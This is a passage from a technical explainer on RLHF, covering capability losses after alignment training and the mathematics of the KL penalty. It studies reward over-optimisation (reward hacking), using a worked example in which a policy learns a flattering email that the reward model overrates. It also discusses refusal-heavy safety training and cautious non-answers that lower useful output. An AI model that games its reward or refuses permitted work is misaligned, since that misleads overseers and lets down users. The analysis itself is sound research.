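
The loss attributed to RLHF depends on whether the PPO model is compared with GPT-3 or with the SFT model. On SQuADv2, the PPO model scores 17.80 points below GPT-3 and 13.95 below the SFT model, so SFT seems to account for about a fifth of the loss. On DROP without solved examples, GPT-3 scores 27.53, the SFT model 15.79 and the PPO model 13.08, so the loss is 14.45 points relative to GPT-3 but only 2.71 relative to the SFT model. On DROP with solved examples, the SFT model scores slightly higher than GPT-3, so the loss is larger relative to the SFT model (8.07 points).

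The SFT model in the table is not the one that PPO started from. Ouyang and colleagues trained the tabulated model for 16 passes over the demonstrations, but the one they used for PPO had only two passes, with 10% pretraining data mixed in. It had less opportunity to forget, so losses that the table seems to show occurring during SFT may have happened during PPO. Another of their plots supports this suspicion. It follows a 1.3-billion-parameter run that also included pretraining text, and the model was better than GPT-3 on both DROP and SQuADv2 at the start of that run.

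Lin and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring losses of ability relative to the model from which their preference training started. They describe their method as similar to that of Ouyang and colleagues, whose InstructGPT paper instead reports losses relative to GPT-3.

### What happens as the reward rises

Comparing two checkpoints can't show when the damage between them occurred. Lin and colleagues followed OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, through training on a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They mainly used rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which applies best-of-n in repeated rounds. In each round, the model wrote 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best response to each prompt, and the model trained on those by imitation. The loss function is the same as in SFT, but the model writes its own training data and a learned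 reward model selects it.

As the reward rose, scores for French translation and reading comprehension kept falling, while common-sense scores rose and then fell. A developer who tested only common sense, and only early in the run, would have concluded that the training improved general ability.

The common-sense curve has the same shape as the gold reward curves in the previous section, but it is not evidence of over-optimisation, because the reward model was not meant to predict scores on science questions. Lin and colleagues did not measure a separate gold reward, so the responses may have been getting more helpful throughout.

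### Lower scores with other causes

A score can fall even though the model knows as much as before. Ouyang and colleagues marked the DROP answers by F1, which measures the overlap between the words of the response and those of the target:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{shared words}}{\text{words in response} + \text{words in target}}.$$

One of their example questions asks which age group had the second most people, and the target answer is "25 to 44". A model that writes exactly this scores 100%. A model that writes "People aged 25 to 44 were second" is just as correct, but only three of its seven words match the target, so it scores 60%. The scoring program also cut every response at the first line break, so a model that wrote a polite introduction and put the answer on the next line would have scored close to zero. Fine-tuning on conversations could plausibly teach either habit, and neither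 would affect multiple-choice scores. This may explain part of the difference in the table between writing answers and choosing them.

A model's score can also fall because it declines to answer, even if it hasn't lost any knowledge. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that tempt models to repeat common misconceptions, the 175-billion-parameter PPO model gave answers that were both true and informative 75.2% of the time. When the researchers kept the same weights but added an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, this fell to 58.8%, while the share of answers that were true rose from 75.5% to 94.4%. Fine-tuning that taught a model to be this cautious without the instruction would also lower its score for true and informative answers.

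Fine-tuning may also reduce the variety of a model's answers. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each question from TruthfulQA and grouped those that were nearly the same. All ten answers fell into one group on 1.0% of questions for the pretrained version of Qwen3-14B and on 28.5% for the aligned version. Many benchmarks give credit if any of several attempts is right, and repetition lowers scores on these. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each problem on any independent attempt. Ten attempts would solve about 97% of the problems. If the model instead gave one fixed answer to each problem, and 30% of those answers were right, ten attempts would solve only 30%, even though accuracy on a single attempt would be 30% in both cases.

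The comparison between the two Qwen models covers all the training between them, so it can't identify which stage was responsible. Liu also tested a chain of related models at each stage and found single-group rates of 0.0% after pretraining, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. A different recipe that combined DPO with verifiable rewards ended at 0.5%. Preference training can narrow a model's answers, but how much depends heavily on the recipe.

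SFT on a narrow task can change a model's output format in ways that matter greatly to users. Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared 19 fine-tuned models with their parents and found that general scores fell by an average of 33.2 percentage points across 11 measures. The two largest falls come from three models fine-tuned to estimate the nutritional content of meals described in English. These three models answered in the user's language 1.9% of the time, down from 77.3%, and recognised that an input was not about food 22.6% of the time, down from 98.8%. Without these two measures, the average fall is 23.7 points.

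The models fine-tuned for mathematics increased their correct solutions on one benchmark from 40.6% to 65.0%, but their compliance with its formatting rules fell from 50.1% to 21.3%. One model solved the problem but wrote a capital R where the prompt required lower case. This is a failure to follow instructions, though calling it lost knowledge would be misleading. Formatting can't explain every loss, however, since the share of correct answers on SQuADv2 also fell from 86.1% to 62.5% for the models fine-tuned for coding.

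### Hidden or erased

If a model still has an ability but no longer expresses it, a better prompt or a little retraining may bring it back, while an erased ability has to be learned again. An easy way to test for this difference is to put solved examples in the prompt, which show the model what kind of answer to give. This table shows the results for the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT models. Each figure is the loss relative to GPT-3 with the same kind of prompt, so a negative number is a gain.

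| Benchmark | SFT, no examples | SFT, with examples | PPO, no examples | PPO, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 11.74 | −0.58 | 14.45 | 7.49 |
| SQuADv2 | 6.63 | 3.85 | 20.62 | 17.80 |
| French to English | 2.02 | 4.86 | 14.76 | 13.35 |

A few solved examples in the prompt remove the SFT model's entire performance loss on DROP, so the model still had the ability. They remove about half of the PPO model's loss on DROP, but very little of its loss on SQuADv2 or translation. RLHF may have erased those abilities, or it may have made the model worse at learning from examples in a prompt.

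A stricter test retrains the model on some of what it seems to have forgotten. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) trained a model on one task and then another, and performance on the first task collapsed within 150 steps. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on half of the first task's data and tested it on the other half. Performance recovered, which should not have happened if the knowledge had been lost, so they called the apparent loss "spurious forgetting".

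Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, taught a small transformer the biographies of two sets of fictitious people, A and B. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose biographies overlapped only with those of set B. Recall of set A collapsed well before the model had learned the new facts. As the fine-tuning continued, recall of A partly returned without any retraining on those facts, then declined slowly and did not recover again.

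To explain this, they built a much simpler network. Each fact links a subject to an answer, and the network represents subject $i$ by a vector

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i,$$

where $\mu$ is common to all subjects and $e_i$ is particular to one. In high dimensions the $e_i$ are nearly at right angles to each other, so the overlap between any two subjects is about $\alpha$. Learning a new fact moves the internal state of every old fact in proportion to this overlap. If all the new answers come from one half of the vocabulary, the updates agree, and the old facts all move in the same direction, towards that half. The network then gives wrong answers about set A. But the facts have kept their positions relative to each other. Even at the lowest point, most facts in A still ranked their correct answer first among the answers in A's half of the vocabulary.

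The recovery depends on normalisation, a standard step in transformers that keeps internal states at a fixed size. A large common shift therefore shrinks the details that distinguish one subject from another. The network needs those details for the new facts too, so further training reduces the shift and the old facts become readable again. However, small changes specific to each old fact keep accumulating and cause the slow, lasting decline. In a pretrained language model that Palit and colleagues also tested, old facts came back during training only if the new subjects gave no clue to their answers, but removing a single direction from each weight update restored them.

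Luo, Lee and colleagues found a similar separation for skills in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026). They pretrained transformers on an artificial grammar, deleted half of its rules, and continued training on text that used only the remaining rules. The models soon stopped using the deleted rules in the text they wrote. But when those rules appeared earlier in a text, the models could still interpret them and predict the next token almost perfectly. This ability deteriorated only after training for orders of magnitude longer. Halving the learning rate (the size of each update) should double the time it takes to suppress the behaviour but quadruple the time it takes to lose the underlying representation. A model pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one behaved similarly.

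All three experiments used imitation training, often on artificial data, and nobody has shown that the same timescales apply to RLHF. If they do, RLHF mostly hides abilities when the run is short and gentle, but destroys them when it is long.

Other methods restore general scores without showing that the fine-tuned weights still contain the ability. Tang, Hua and colleagues gave the fine-tuned model's response to its parent, which then wrote the final answer. This closed 94.2% of the gap on general tasks, but the parent had never lost the abilities. In *HyperRepair*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing the fine-tuned model itself by freezing its weights and attaching a small side network that corrects its internal states just before the output. General scores reached 93.4% of the original models' level. The side network has about 0.13% as many parameters as the model,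 so it probably relies on a lot of knowledge that survives in the frozen weights. But the method learns its corrections from labelled examples of general tasks, so some of the improvement may be new learning.

### Models that lost little or nothing

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published the main contrary result in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Their small models got worse on standard benchmarks after RLHF. Their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no solved examples and did about the same when it did. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams before RLHF and 74.0% after.

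With solved examples in the prompt, the largest InstructGPT model lost the most between GPT-3 and PPO on SQuADv2, DROP and translation. Its SQuADv2 score fell by 17.80 points, compared with 10.75 for the smallest model and 9.99 for the middle one. These results don't fit the idea that large models have capacity to spare and can learn new behaviour without losing old skills.

The type of test may explain more of the disagreement between studies than model size does. The GPT-4 comparison used only multiple-choice questions, as did most of the benchmarks in Bai and colleagues' study. InstructGPT also lost little on multiple-choice questions, and its big losses were on tasks that required written answers. The GPT-4 and Bai results are therefore good evidence that RLHF need not remove knowledge from a large model, but weaker evidence that the model will still translate or answer reading questions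 as well as before. The training methods also differed, and no study has varied model size, training method and answer format separately.

The GPT-4 report also describes a loss that the average exam score does not measure. Before RLHF, the model's confidence in its answers closely matched how often they were right, but after RLHF the match was much worse.

### The safety tax on reasoning models

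Since 2025, much of the discussion has moved to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. Training them to reason often makes them more willing to answer harmful requests, so developers add safety training afterwards. *Safety Tax* (2025) named the resulting loss of reasoning ability and measured it in two models, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and LIMO. Fine-tuning them on a dataset of direct refusals made harmful responses rarer but lowered reasoning accuracy by 15.16 and 14.64 points. A second safety dataset, whose examples contain longer reasoning by a related DeepSeek model, also lowered reasoning accuracy, and it left the DeepSeek model less safe than the refusals had.

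In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured larger losses in a smaller model, s1.1-7B. They trained it by SFT on three safety datasets and averaged its accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks.

| Model | Average reasoning accuracy | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B before safety training | 57.8% | 38.3% |
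| After direct refusals | 18.5% | 99.5% |
| After STAR-1 (reasoning about safety policies) | 40.7% | 98.4% |
| After R1-ACT (structured assessment of harm) | 21.1% | 98.4% |

Fine-tuning on direct refusals reduced the model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of difficult mathematics problems, from 81.4% to 10.2%. The refusal examples contain short, fixed pieces of reasoning, so the model may have learned to think briefly about everything. It is unlikely that five passes over these examples erased most of its mathematical knowledge.

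The paper's other results are consistent with this explanation. Xie and colleagues had s1.1-7B rewrite the safety examples in its own words before training on them. For direct refusals, this raised average reasoning accuracy after training from 18.5% to 48.7%, and the safety score was still 96.3%. However, the rewritten data left losses of 9 to 16 points across the three datasets. The researchers also found that ten safety examples were enough to make the model refuse effectively, and they suggest that safety training mainly activates knowledge the model already has.

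The size of the loss again depends on the baseline. The reasoning model, s1.1-7B, was built from an ordinary chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which averages 40.2% on the same four benchmarks. The STAR-1 version averages 40.7%, which is 17.1 points below the reasoning model but no worse than the chat model, so safety training in effect cancelled the average gain from reasoning training.

The evaluation's token limit may also distort these figures. It allowed 5,000 tokens for the thinking and the answer together, and a reasoning model can reach that limit before it answers. This might be why s1.1-7B scores only 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, when the chat model scores 57.4%. If the limit mainly lowered s1.1-7B's scores from before its safety training, when it probably thought for longer, the true safety tax is larger than the table shows. If safety training made some responses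 longer or stopped them from finishing, the true tax is smaller. Repeating the tests with a higher limit, and counting unfinished answers and refusals separately from wrong ones, would show which it is.

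## What the KL penalty makes the model do

Developers usually try to limit both over-optimisation and the loss of other abilities by charging the policy for moving away from the reference policy. For a given prompt, training then maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r$ is the proxy reward and β is the price of one nat of divergence. If β is 0.5, a policy that drifts by two nats has to earn one extra point of reward to break even.

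### The best policy under the penalty

This objective has an exact solution. The divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, so both terms fit under one average:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Dividing it by its sum, $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, gives

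$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

$Z$ doesn't depend on the policy, and the last divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So the best policy is $\pi^*$, which multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and renormalises. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes this as tilting the reference policy toward high-reward responses. A very large β leaves the reference policy almost unchanged, and as β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the response with the highest reward.

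Suppose the landlord prompt has three possible responses. A plain email has a reference probability of 0.70 and a proxy reward of 1. A courteous email has a probability of 0.29 and a reward of 2. A long, flattering email has a probability of 0.01 and a reward of 5. The gold rewards are 1, 2 and 0, so the proxy reward is correct for the first two emails and far too high for the third. At β = 1 the weights are $0.70e^1 = 1.90$, $0.29e^2 = 2.14$ and $0.01e^5 = 1.48$, and dividing each by their sum gives the third row of this table.

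| Policy | Plain | Courteous | Flattering | Proxy reward | Gold reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 70% | 29% | 1% | 1.33 | 1.28 | 0 |
| β = 2 | 56% | 38% | 6% | 1.62 | 1.32 | 0.08 |
| β = 1 | 34% | 39% | 27% | 2.46 | 1.12 | 0.75 |
| β = 0.5 | 2% | 7% | 91% | 4.72 | 0.15 | 3.95 |

At β = 2 the courteous email gains more probability than the flattering one, and the gold reward rises slightly. At lower values of β the flattering email comes to dominate. The highest gold reward for any β is about 1.32, at β = 2.3, whereas a policy that always wrote the courteous email would get 2. The penalty limits both the good change and the bad one, because it depends only on how far the probabilities have moved.

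The formula also gives the exchange rate between rarity and reward. For two responses $a$ and $b$,

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\, e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta},$$

so a response that starts out $k$ times rarer catches up once its reward is higher by $\beta \log k$. The flattering email is 29 times rarer than the courteous one and scores 3 points more, so it becomes the more common of the two when β falls below 0.89. InstructGPT's β was 0.02. At that price, a response a million times rarer than another needs only 0.28 more points of reward to become equally common, and under the Bradley-Terry model 0.28 points means that labellers would prefer it 57% of the time. Real runs stop long before they reach this optimum, but a β that small would do very little to stop a run that kept going.

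### The optimum as a Bayesian update

In Bayesian inference, the posterior is the prior times the likelihood of the evidence, renormalised. The formula for $\pi^*$ has the same form. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) argues that RLHF should be understood this way, with the reference policy as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence about which responses are good.

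β then sets how seriously to take the evidence. At β = 1, the rewards favour the flattering email over the courteous one by a factor of $e^3$, or about 20. At β = 0.5 the factor is 403, which is 20 squared, as if the same evidence had arrived twice from independent sources. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) makes the same point about the extremes: a strong penalty gives a modest update, while a very weak one treats the reward as the absolute truth.

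The Bayesian view helps explain why RLHF needs a penalty even with a perfect reward model. Without a penalty, the optimal policy produces only the highest-scoring response, and a language model that always writes the same email isn't very useful, even if the email is excellent. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. With the penalty, every response that the reference policy can produce keeps some probability, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this that the policy cannot collapse. This guarantee is weak because it would hold even if a response's probability fell to $10^{-30}$. At β = 0.5, the plain email falls from 70% of responses to 2%.

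Korbak and colleagues also separate choosing a target distribution from getting the model to match it. In the example, the target is wrong because the reward model scores flattery too highly, so a better training algorithm would only reach the flattering emails sooner. The algorithm still matters because real runs only approximate the target. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) derived a new algorithm for the same objective and tested it on summarisation and dialogue. It optimised the objective about as well as PPO, but a language model judge consistently preferred its responses to PPO's.

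Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian view gives little help with choosing β. They also say that it does not yet explain why reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence in Bai and colleagues' experiments at Anthropic. A partial explanation is that, if rewards under the reference policy are Gaussian, the optimum for each β exactly reaches the limit in Aouad and colleagues' theory, a gain of $\sqrt{2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ standard deviations. This result describes the optima at different values of β, though, and a training run need not pass through them.

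### What each direction of the KL penalises

The usual penalty, the reverse KL, is large when the policy often produces something that the reference policy rarely would, but it increases very little when the policy abandons a behaviour. If the policy stops producing a set of responses with total reference probability $q$ and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest the same, the divergence is $-\log(1-q)$, which is about 0.01 nats for a behaviour that made up 1% of the reference policy's responses.

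The penalty also covers only the prompts in the training run. If a policy is fine-tuned on emails, the penalty measures how far its emails drift from the reference model's, but it doesn't measure changes in the policy's French translations. This is one reason to doubt that the penalty protects general abilities, and a later section covers the evidence.

The forward KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, is instead infinite if the policy completely drops anything that the reference policy produces. Using it as the penalty gives a different optimum,

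$$\pi^*_{\text{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda - r(y)},$$

where λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. A response's share now falls in inverse proportion to $\lambda - r$, not exponentially. At β = 0.5, the plain email keeps 9% of the probability, compared with 2% under reverse KL.

The forward KL is much worse at keeping out a rare exploit. At β = 1 the flattering email gets 73% of the probability, compared with 27% under reverse KL. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves a bound that explains this. If the top-scoring response has reference probability $p$ and beats every other response by at least Δ, then all the others together get at most $\beta(1-p)/\Delta$. In the example that is 0.33, so the flattering email must get at least 67%. The bound hardly depends on $p$. If the reference policy wrote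 the flattering email once in a million responses, the forward-KL optimum would still give it more than 70%, while the reverse-KL optimum would give it 0.004%. (A real run would first have to sample the email in order to learn from it.)

Comparing the two directions at the same β is a little unfair, because a nat of forward KL is not equivalent to a nat of reverse KL. With forward KL, a β of about 2.8 lowers the share of flattering emails to the same 27%. The gold reward is then 0.99, compared with 1.12 under reverse KL, because the policy writes more plain emails and fewer courteous ones. In this example, forward KL keeps more of the old behaviour, but reverse KL protects better against over-optimisation.

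### Estimating the penalty from samples

Developers estimate the divergence from the log-ratios of sampled responses. A language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for each token, so each log-ratio is a sum:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \sum_t \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}.$$

If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference policy gives it 0.3, that token adds 0.69 nats to the KL estimate. Small changes add up over a long response. A hundred tokens that are each 1.2 times as likely as under the reference policy add 18 nats. At β = 0.02, this lowers the reward by 0.36 points.

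Averaging this log-ratio over samples is the simplest estimator, which the literature calls K1. It gives the right answer on average, but single values are noisy and can be negative. Two alternatives are never negative. K2 is half the square of the log-ratio. K3 adds a term that averages to zero:

$$K_3 = \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - 1.$$

The next table applies all three to the β = 1 policy from the example, whose true divergence is 0.75 nats.

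| Response | Share of samples | K1 | K2 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 34% | −0.71 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Courteous | 39% | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Flattering | 27% | 3.29 | 5.41 | 2.33 |
| Average | | 0.75 | 1.56 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation | | 1.60 | 2.34 | 0.96 |

K3 looks like the best choice because it has the right average and the least noise. K2 averages about twice the true value here, although it is accurate when the two policies are close. But K3 can lose its advantage when the policy gives a token a far lower probability than the reference policy does. If the reference policy gives the token a probability of 0.5 and the policy gives it 0.001, K3 is 493 on the rare occasions when the policy samples it. This may be why *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) found sudden spikes in the gradient with K3 and stable training with K2, though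 it studied diffusion models, which generate text differently from ordinary language models.

### How a correct estimate can give a faulty gradient

Developers put the penalty in either the reward or the loss. PPO-style RLHF subtracts it from the reward, so each token's reward is −β times its log-ratio, and the last token's reward also includes the reward model's score. GRPO popularised adding the penalty directly to the loss and letting the software differentiate it. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, showed that this second method usually gives the wrong gradient, although the two look equivalent.

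The divergence depends on the policy in two ways: through the number attached to each response, and through how often the policy produces that response. Differentiating a sampled estimate captures only the first. With K1 in the loss, nothing is left, because the average gradient is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y) = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = 0.$$

The developer sees a penalty in the code and a sensible divergence on the chart, but the penalty only adds noise to the training.

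When K3 is in the loss, its average gradient is that of the forward KL. A developer who set β = 1 and expected the flattering email to get 27% of the probability would be training towards 73%. The 73% figure is exact only for one-token responses. In longer responses, K3 pulls each token's distribution towards the reference policy's, in contexts that the trained policy has written. Tang and Munos show that the resulting gradient is not that of any standard divergence between whole responses, and they call this a bug rather than a design choice. K2 gives the wrong value but the right gradient for a single token. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) therefore suggests combining K3's value, which is correct, with K2's gradient.

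With a per-token penalty in the loss, even a correct one, each token is penalised only for its own divergence from the reference policy, not for any divergence it causes in later tokens. An opening line of flattery, for example, may make the rest of the email drift far from anything the reference policy would write. When the penalty is in the reward, the penalties on those later tokens also count against the opening line.

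*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a verifiable reward, at β values from 0.05 to 1.

| Estimator and place | Gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero on average | Unstable at some values of β |
| K3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
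| K3 in the loss | Forward KL for each token | Stable |

The collapse with K3 in the reward makes sense for a single token, where the average gradient of the penalty is the gradient of the reverse KL minus the gradient of the forward KL. These gradients nearly cancel close to the reference policy. Further away, the policy can lower its penalty by no longer giving responses the reference policy would give.

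K1 in the reward also gave better models than K3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, the average relative improvement on mathematics was 6% for Qwen and 16% for Llama, and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions it was 19% and 4%. This is good evidence that a KL penalty works better when its gradient is correct. But performance in both stable set-ups was higher when β was lower, so the results don't support using a penalty. The reward also came from a program that checked answers, so the experiment can't show whether a correct gradient reduces over-optimisation of a learned reward.

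The fault matters less when the policy stays close to the reference, because the two directions of KL are then nearly equal. When Tang and Munos trained on mathematics problems with β = 0.001, K3 in the loss gave almost the same reward as the correct gradient at the same divergence. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, where the two models start much further apart. There the correct gradient reduced the divergence, but K3 reduced it only a little. The fault should therefore do the most damage in long runs with a weak penalty.

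All of this assumes on-policy training. Large runs often save time by generating responses with a slightly older copy of the policy, in which case none of these set-ups gives the exact gradient. Shah and colleagues found that K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss still stabilised off-policy training that was unstable without a penalty.

### Clipping the log-ratio

A few responses with extreme log-ratios can dominate the KL estimate, so some implementations clip the log-ratio to a range from −τ to τ. This makes the estimate less noisy, but the penalty on a response stops growing once its log-ratio passes τ. In the example at β = 1, the flattering email's log-ratio is 3.29. If τ is 2.5, the policy that maximises the clipped objective gives that email 88% of the probability, compared with 27% without clipping.

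Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, analysed this trade-off. They bound the gap between the objective measured on a sample and the true objective, which uses the gold reward and the exact KL. With $n$ prompts and $K$ responses to each, the gap is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

$$(1+2\beta\tau)\,\alpha \;+\; C\sqrt{L} \;+\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(|\ell|-\tau)_+\big], \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{\tfrac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}} + \sqrt{\tfrac{\log(4/\delta)}{2nK}}.$$

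The first term is sampling error, which shrinks with more data and grows with τ. The last term is the average amount that clipping removes from the log-ratio ℓ, and more data does not reduce it. Balancing the two means setting τ so that clipping affects a fraction 2α of responses. For δ = 0.05 and four responses per prompt, this clips the most extreme 14% of responses with 1,000 prompts and 1.4% with 100,000.

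This rule seems risky to use during training. The theorem covers only how well a sample measures the objective of a fixed policy, and no experiments support it. In training, the optimiser adapts the policy to the clipping, and the responses with the most extreme log-ratios are often the ones that are most important to restrain.

The middle term of the bound is about over-optimisation. $L$ is the reward model's mean squared error on responses like those it was trained on, and $C$ measures how much the policy's drift can amplify that error:

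$$C = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})^2\big]},$$

if the training prompts are the same and the reference policy wrote the responses that labellers compared. In the example, the reward model is wrong by 5 points on 1% of responses, so $\sqrt{L}$ is 0.5. At β = 0.5, $C$ is 9.1 and the bound is 4.57 points, which is almost exactly how much the proxy reward exceeds the gold reward in the first table.

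$C$ can be large when the KL divergence is small. If a policy raises a one-in-a-million response to 1% of its output, the divergence is only 0.08 nats, but $C$ is about 10. A developer who watches only the KL divergence could miss this change, even though the reward model was probably never trained on that response.

### Fixed or adaptive β

Only the ratio of reward to β affects the optimum, so the same β can have a different effect with a different reward model. If a new reward model gave every email twice the score, β = 1 would have the effect that β = 0.5 does with the current one, and the flattering email's share would rise from 27% to 91%.

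An adaptive β avoids this. The developer chooses a target divergence, and after each batch the program raises β slightly if the measured divergence is above the target and lowers it if below. With a target of 0.75 nats, the doubled rewards would push β up to 2 and the policy would end up the same as before. But the developer has to know the right target. In the example, the gold reward peaks at a divergence of only 0.06 nats, so a program with a target of 0.75 would keep lowering β after the emails had started to get worse.

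### The penalty and PPO's limit on each update

The KL penalty is measured against the frozen reference policy, while PPO's limit on how far each update can move the policy is measured against the policy that generated the current batch. The two are easy to confuse, partly because, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes, PPO's limit can also be a KL term.

The per-batch limit therefore has no effect on the optimum. With no KL penalty and a limit of 20% per batch, the flattering email could go from 1% of responses to more than 91% in 25 batches. The limit is useful because it stops one noisy batch from badly damaging the policy, but a reward model that makes the same mistake in every batch will eventually bring the policy to the same optimum.

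The limit often has no effect. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that many language-model runs take only one gradient step per batch, and at that step the policy is still the one that generated the batch. But practice varies. The 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of the open model Tülu 3 were trained with four passes over each batch and the 405-billion-parameter version with one, while a reasoning recipe called DAPO takes 16 steps per batch. In a run with one step per batch, a developer who removes the KL penalty relies on the learning rate and the length of the run to keep the policy near its starting point.

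## Whether the KL penalty prevents over-optimisation

The usual argument for the KL penalty is that it keeps the policy's responses similar to those the reward model was trained on, where the reward model should be most accurate. Most of the responses that InstructGPT's labellers compared, for example, came from its supervised models. A policy that stays close to the reference policy will mostly write responses of that kind, so the reward model's worst errors will matter less. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still presents the penalty as a typical part of RLHF, used because a policy may otherwise exploit the reward model's errors.

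### Two OpenAI experiments that seem to disagree

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT models with different values of β and had people rate their outputs. Ratings were highest at a β of about 0.01 to 0.02, and poor at both 0 and 2. These runs also included pretraining text, so mixing in other data did not remove the need to choose β well.

Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty in their gold-reward experiment, with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each, and found that the runs all followed the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence. A stronger penalty only made a run settle at a lower divergence. They compare this to early stopping, because a developer could have trained without a penalty, stopped at the same divergence and got the same gold reward.

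The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, as expected from the closed-form optimum in the previous section, which has the highest proxy reward possible for its divergence. But the extra proxy reward brought no measurable gain in gold reward, so the gap between the two grew. For this reason, Gao and colleagues used no penalty in their other runs.

The two findings are compatible because the researchers held different things fixed. Gao and colleagues compared policies at the same divergence. Ouyang and colleagues compared finished models, and their standard run had a fixed length, so β decided how far each policy had moved by the end. The made-up reinforcement learning curve from earlier (α = 1, β = 0.5, with a peak at 7.4 nats) can produce both results:

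| Run | Divergence at the end (nats) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Strong penalty | 1 | 1.00 |
| Moderate penalty | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| No penalty | 40 | 0.49 |
| No penalty, stopped early | 7.4 | 1.36 |

Among the first three models, a moderate penalty gives the best ratings. But all four models fall on a single curve when plotted, which indicates that the penalty adds nothing.

This is probably not the whole explanation. The poor ratings at β = 0 could also come from unstable training, and we can't tell from ratings of finished models whether training was unstable or the policy had passed its peak. Gao and colleagues warn that their result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). They also say that PPO's limit on each update slows the drift from the initial policy. This limit seemed to lead to less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty did,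 and they don't know why.

If the penalty only has the same effect as stopping early, then stopping early without a penalty is often the better choice. One run without a penalty passes through the whole curve, so a developer can save checkpoints, have people rate them and keep the best. Using a penalty requires a separate run for each value of the coefficient β, and choosing between those runs requires the same kind of human ratings.

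A later result suggests that the penalty can do more than this. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared a fixed β with two ways of loosening the penalty during RLHF. One kept the original reference policy and lowered β to β/i in round i. The other kept β constant but replaced the reference policy with the current policy after each round. If every round reached its optimum, the two would produce the same policy, because each round of resetting multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, which gives $e^{ir/\beta}$ after i rounds, the same factor as using β/i with the original reference.

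Lowering β worked better than keeping it fixed, and resetting the reference model worked better than either. The paper attributes this to each reset keeping the policy near a region where the reward model had already proved reliable. At least in this setting, the path the policy takes during training therefore matters as well as where it ends up, and a single curve of gold reward against divergence from the starting model would not show this.

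### When the reward model's errors have heavy tails

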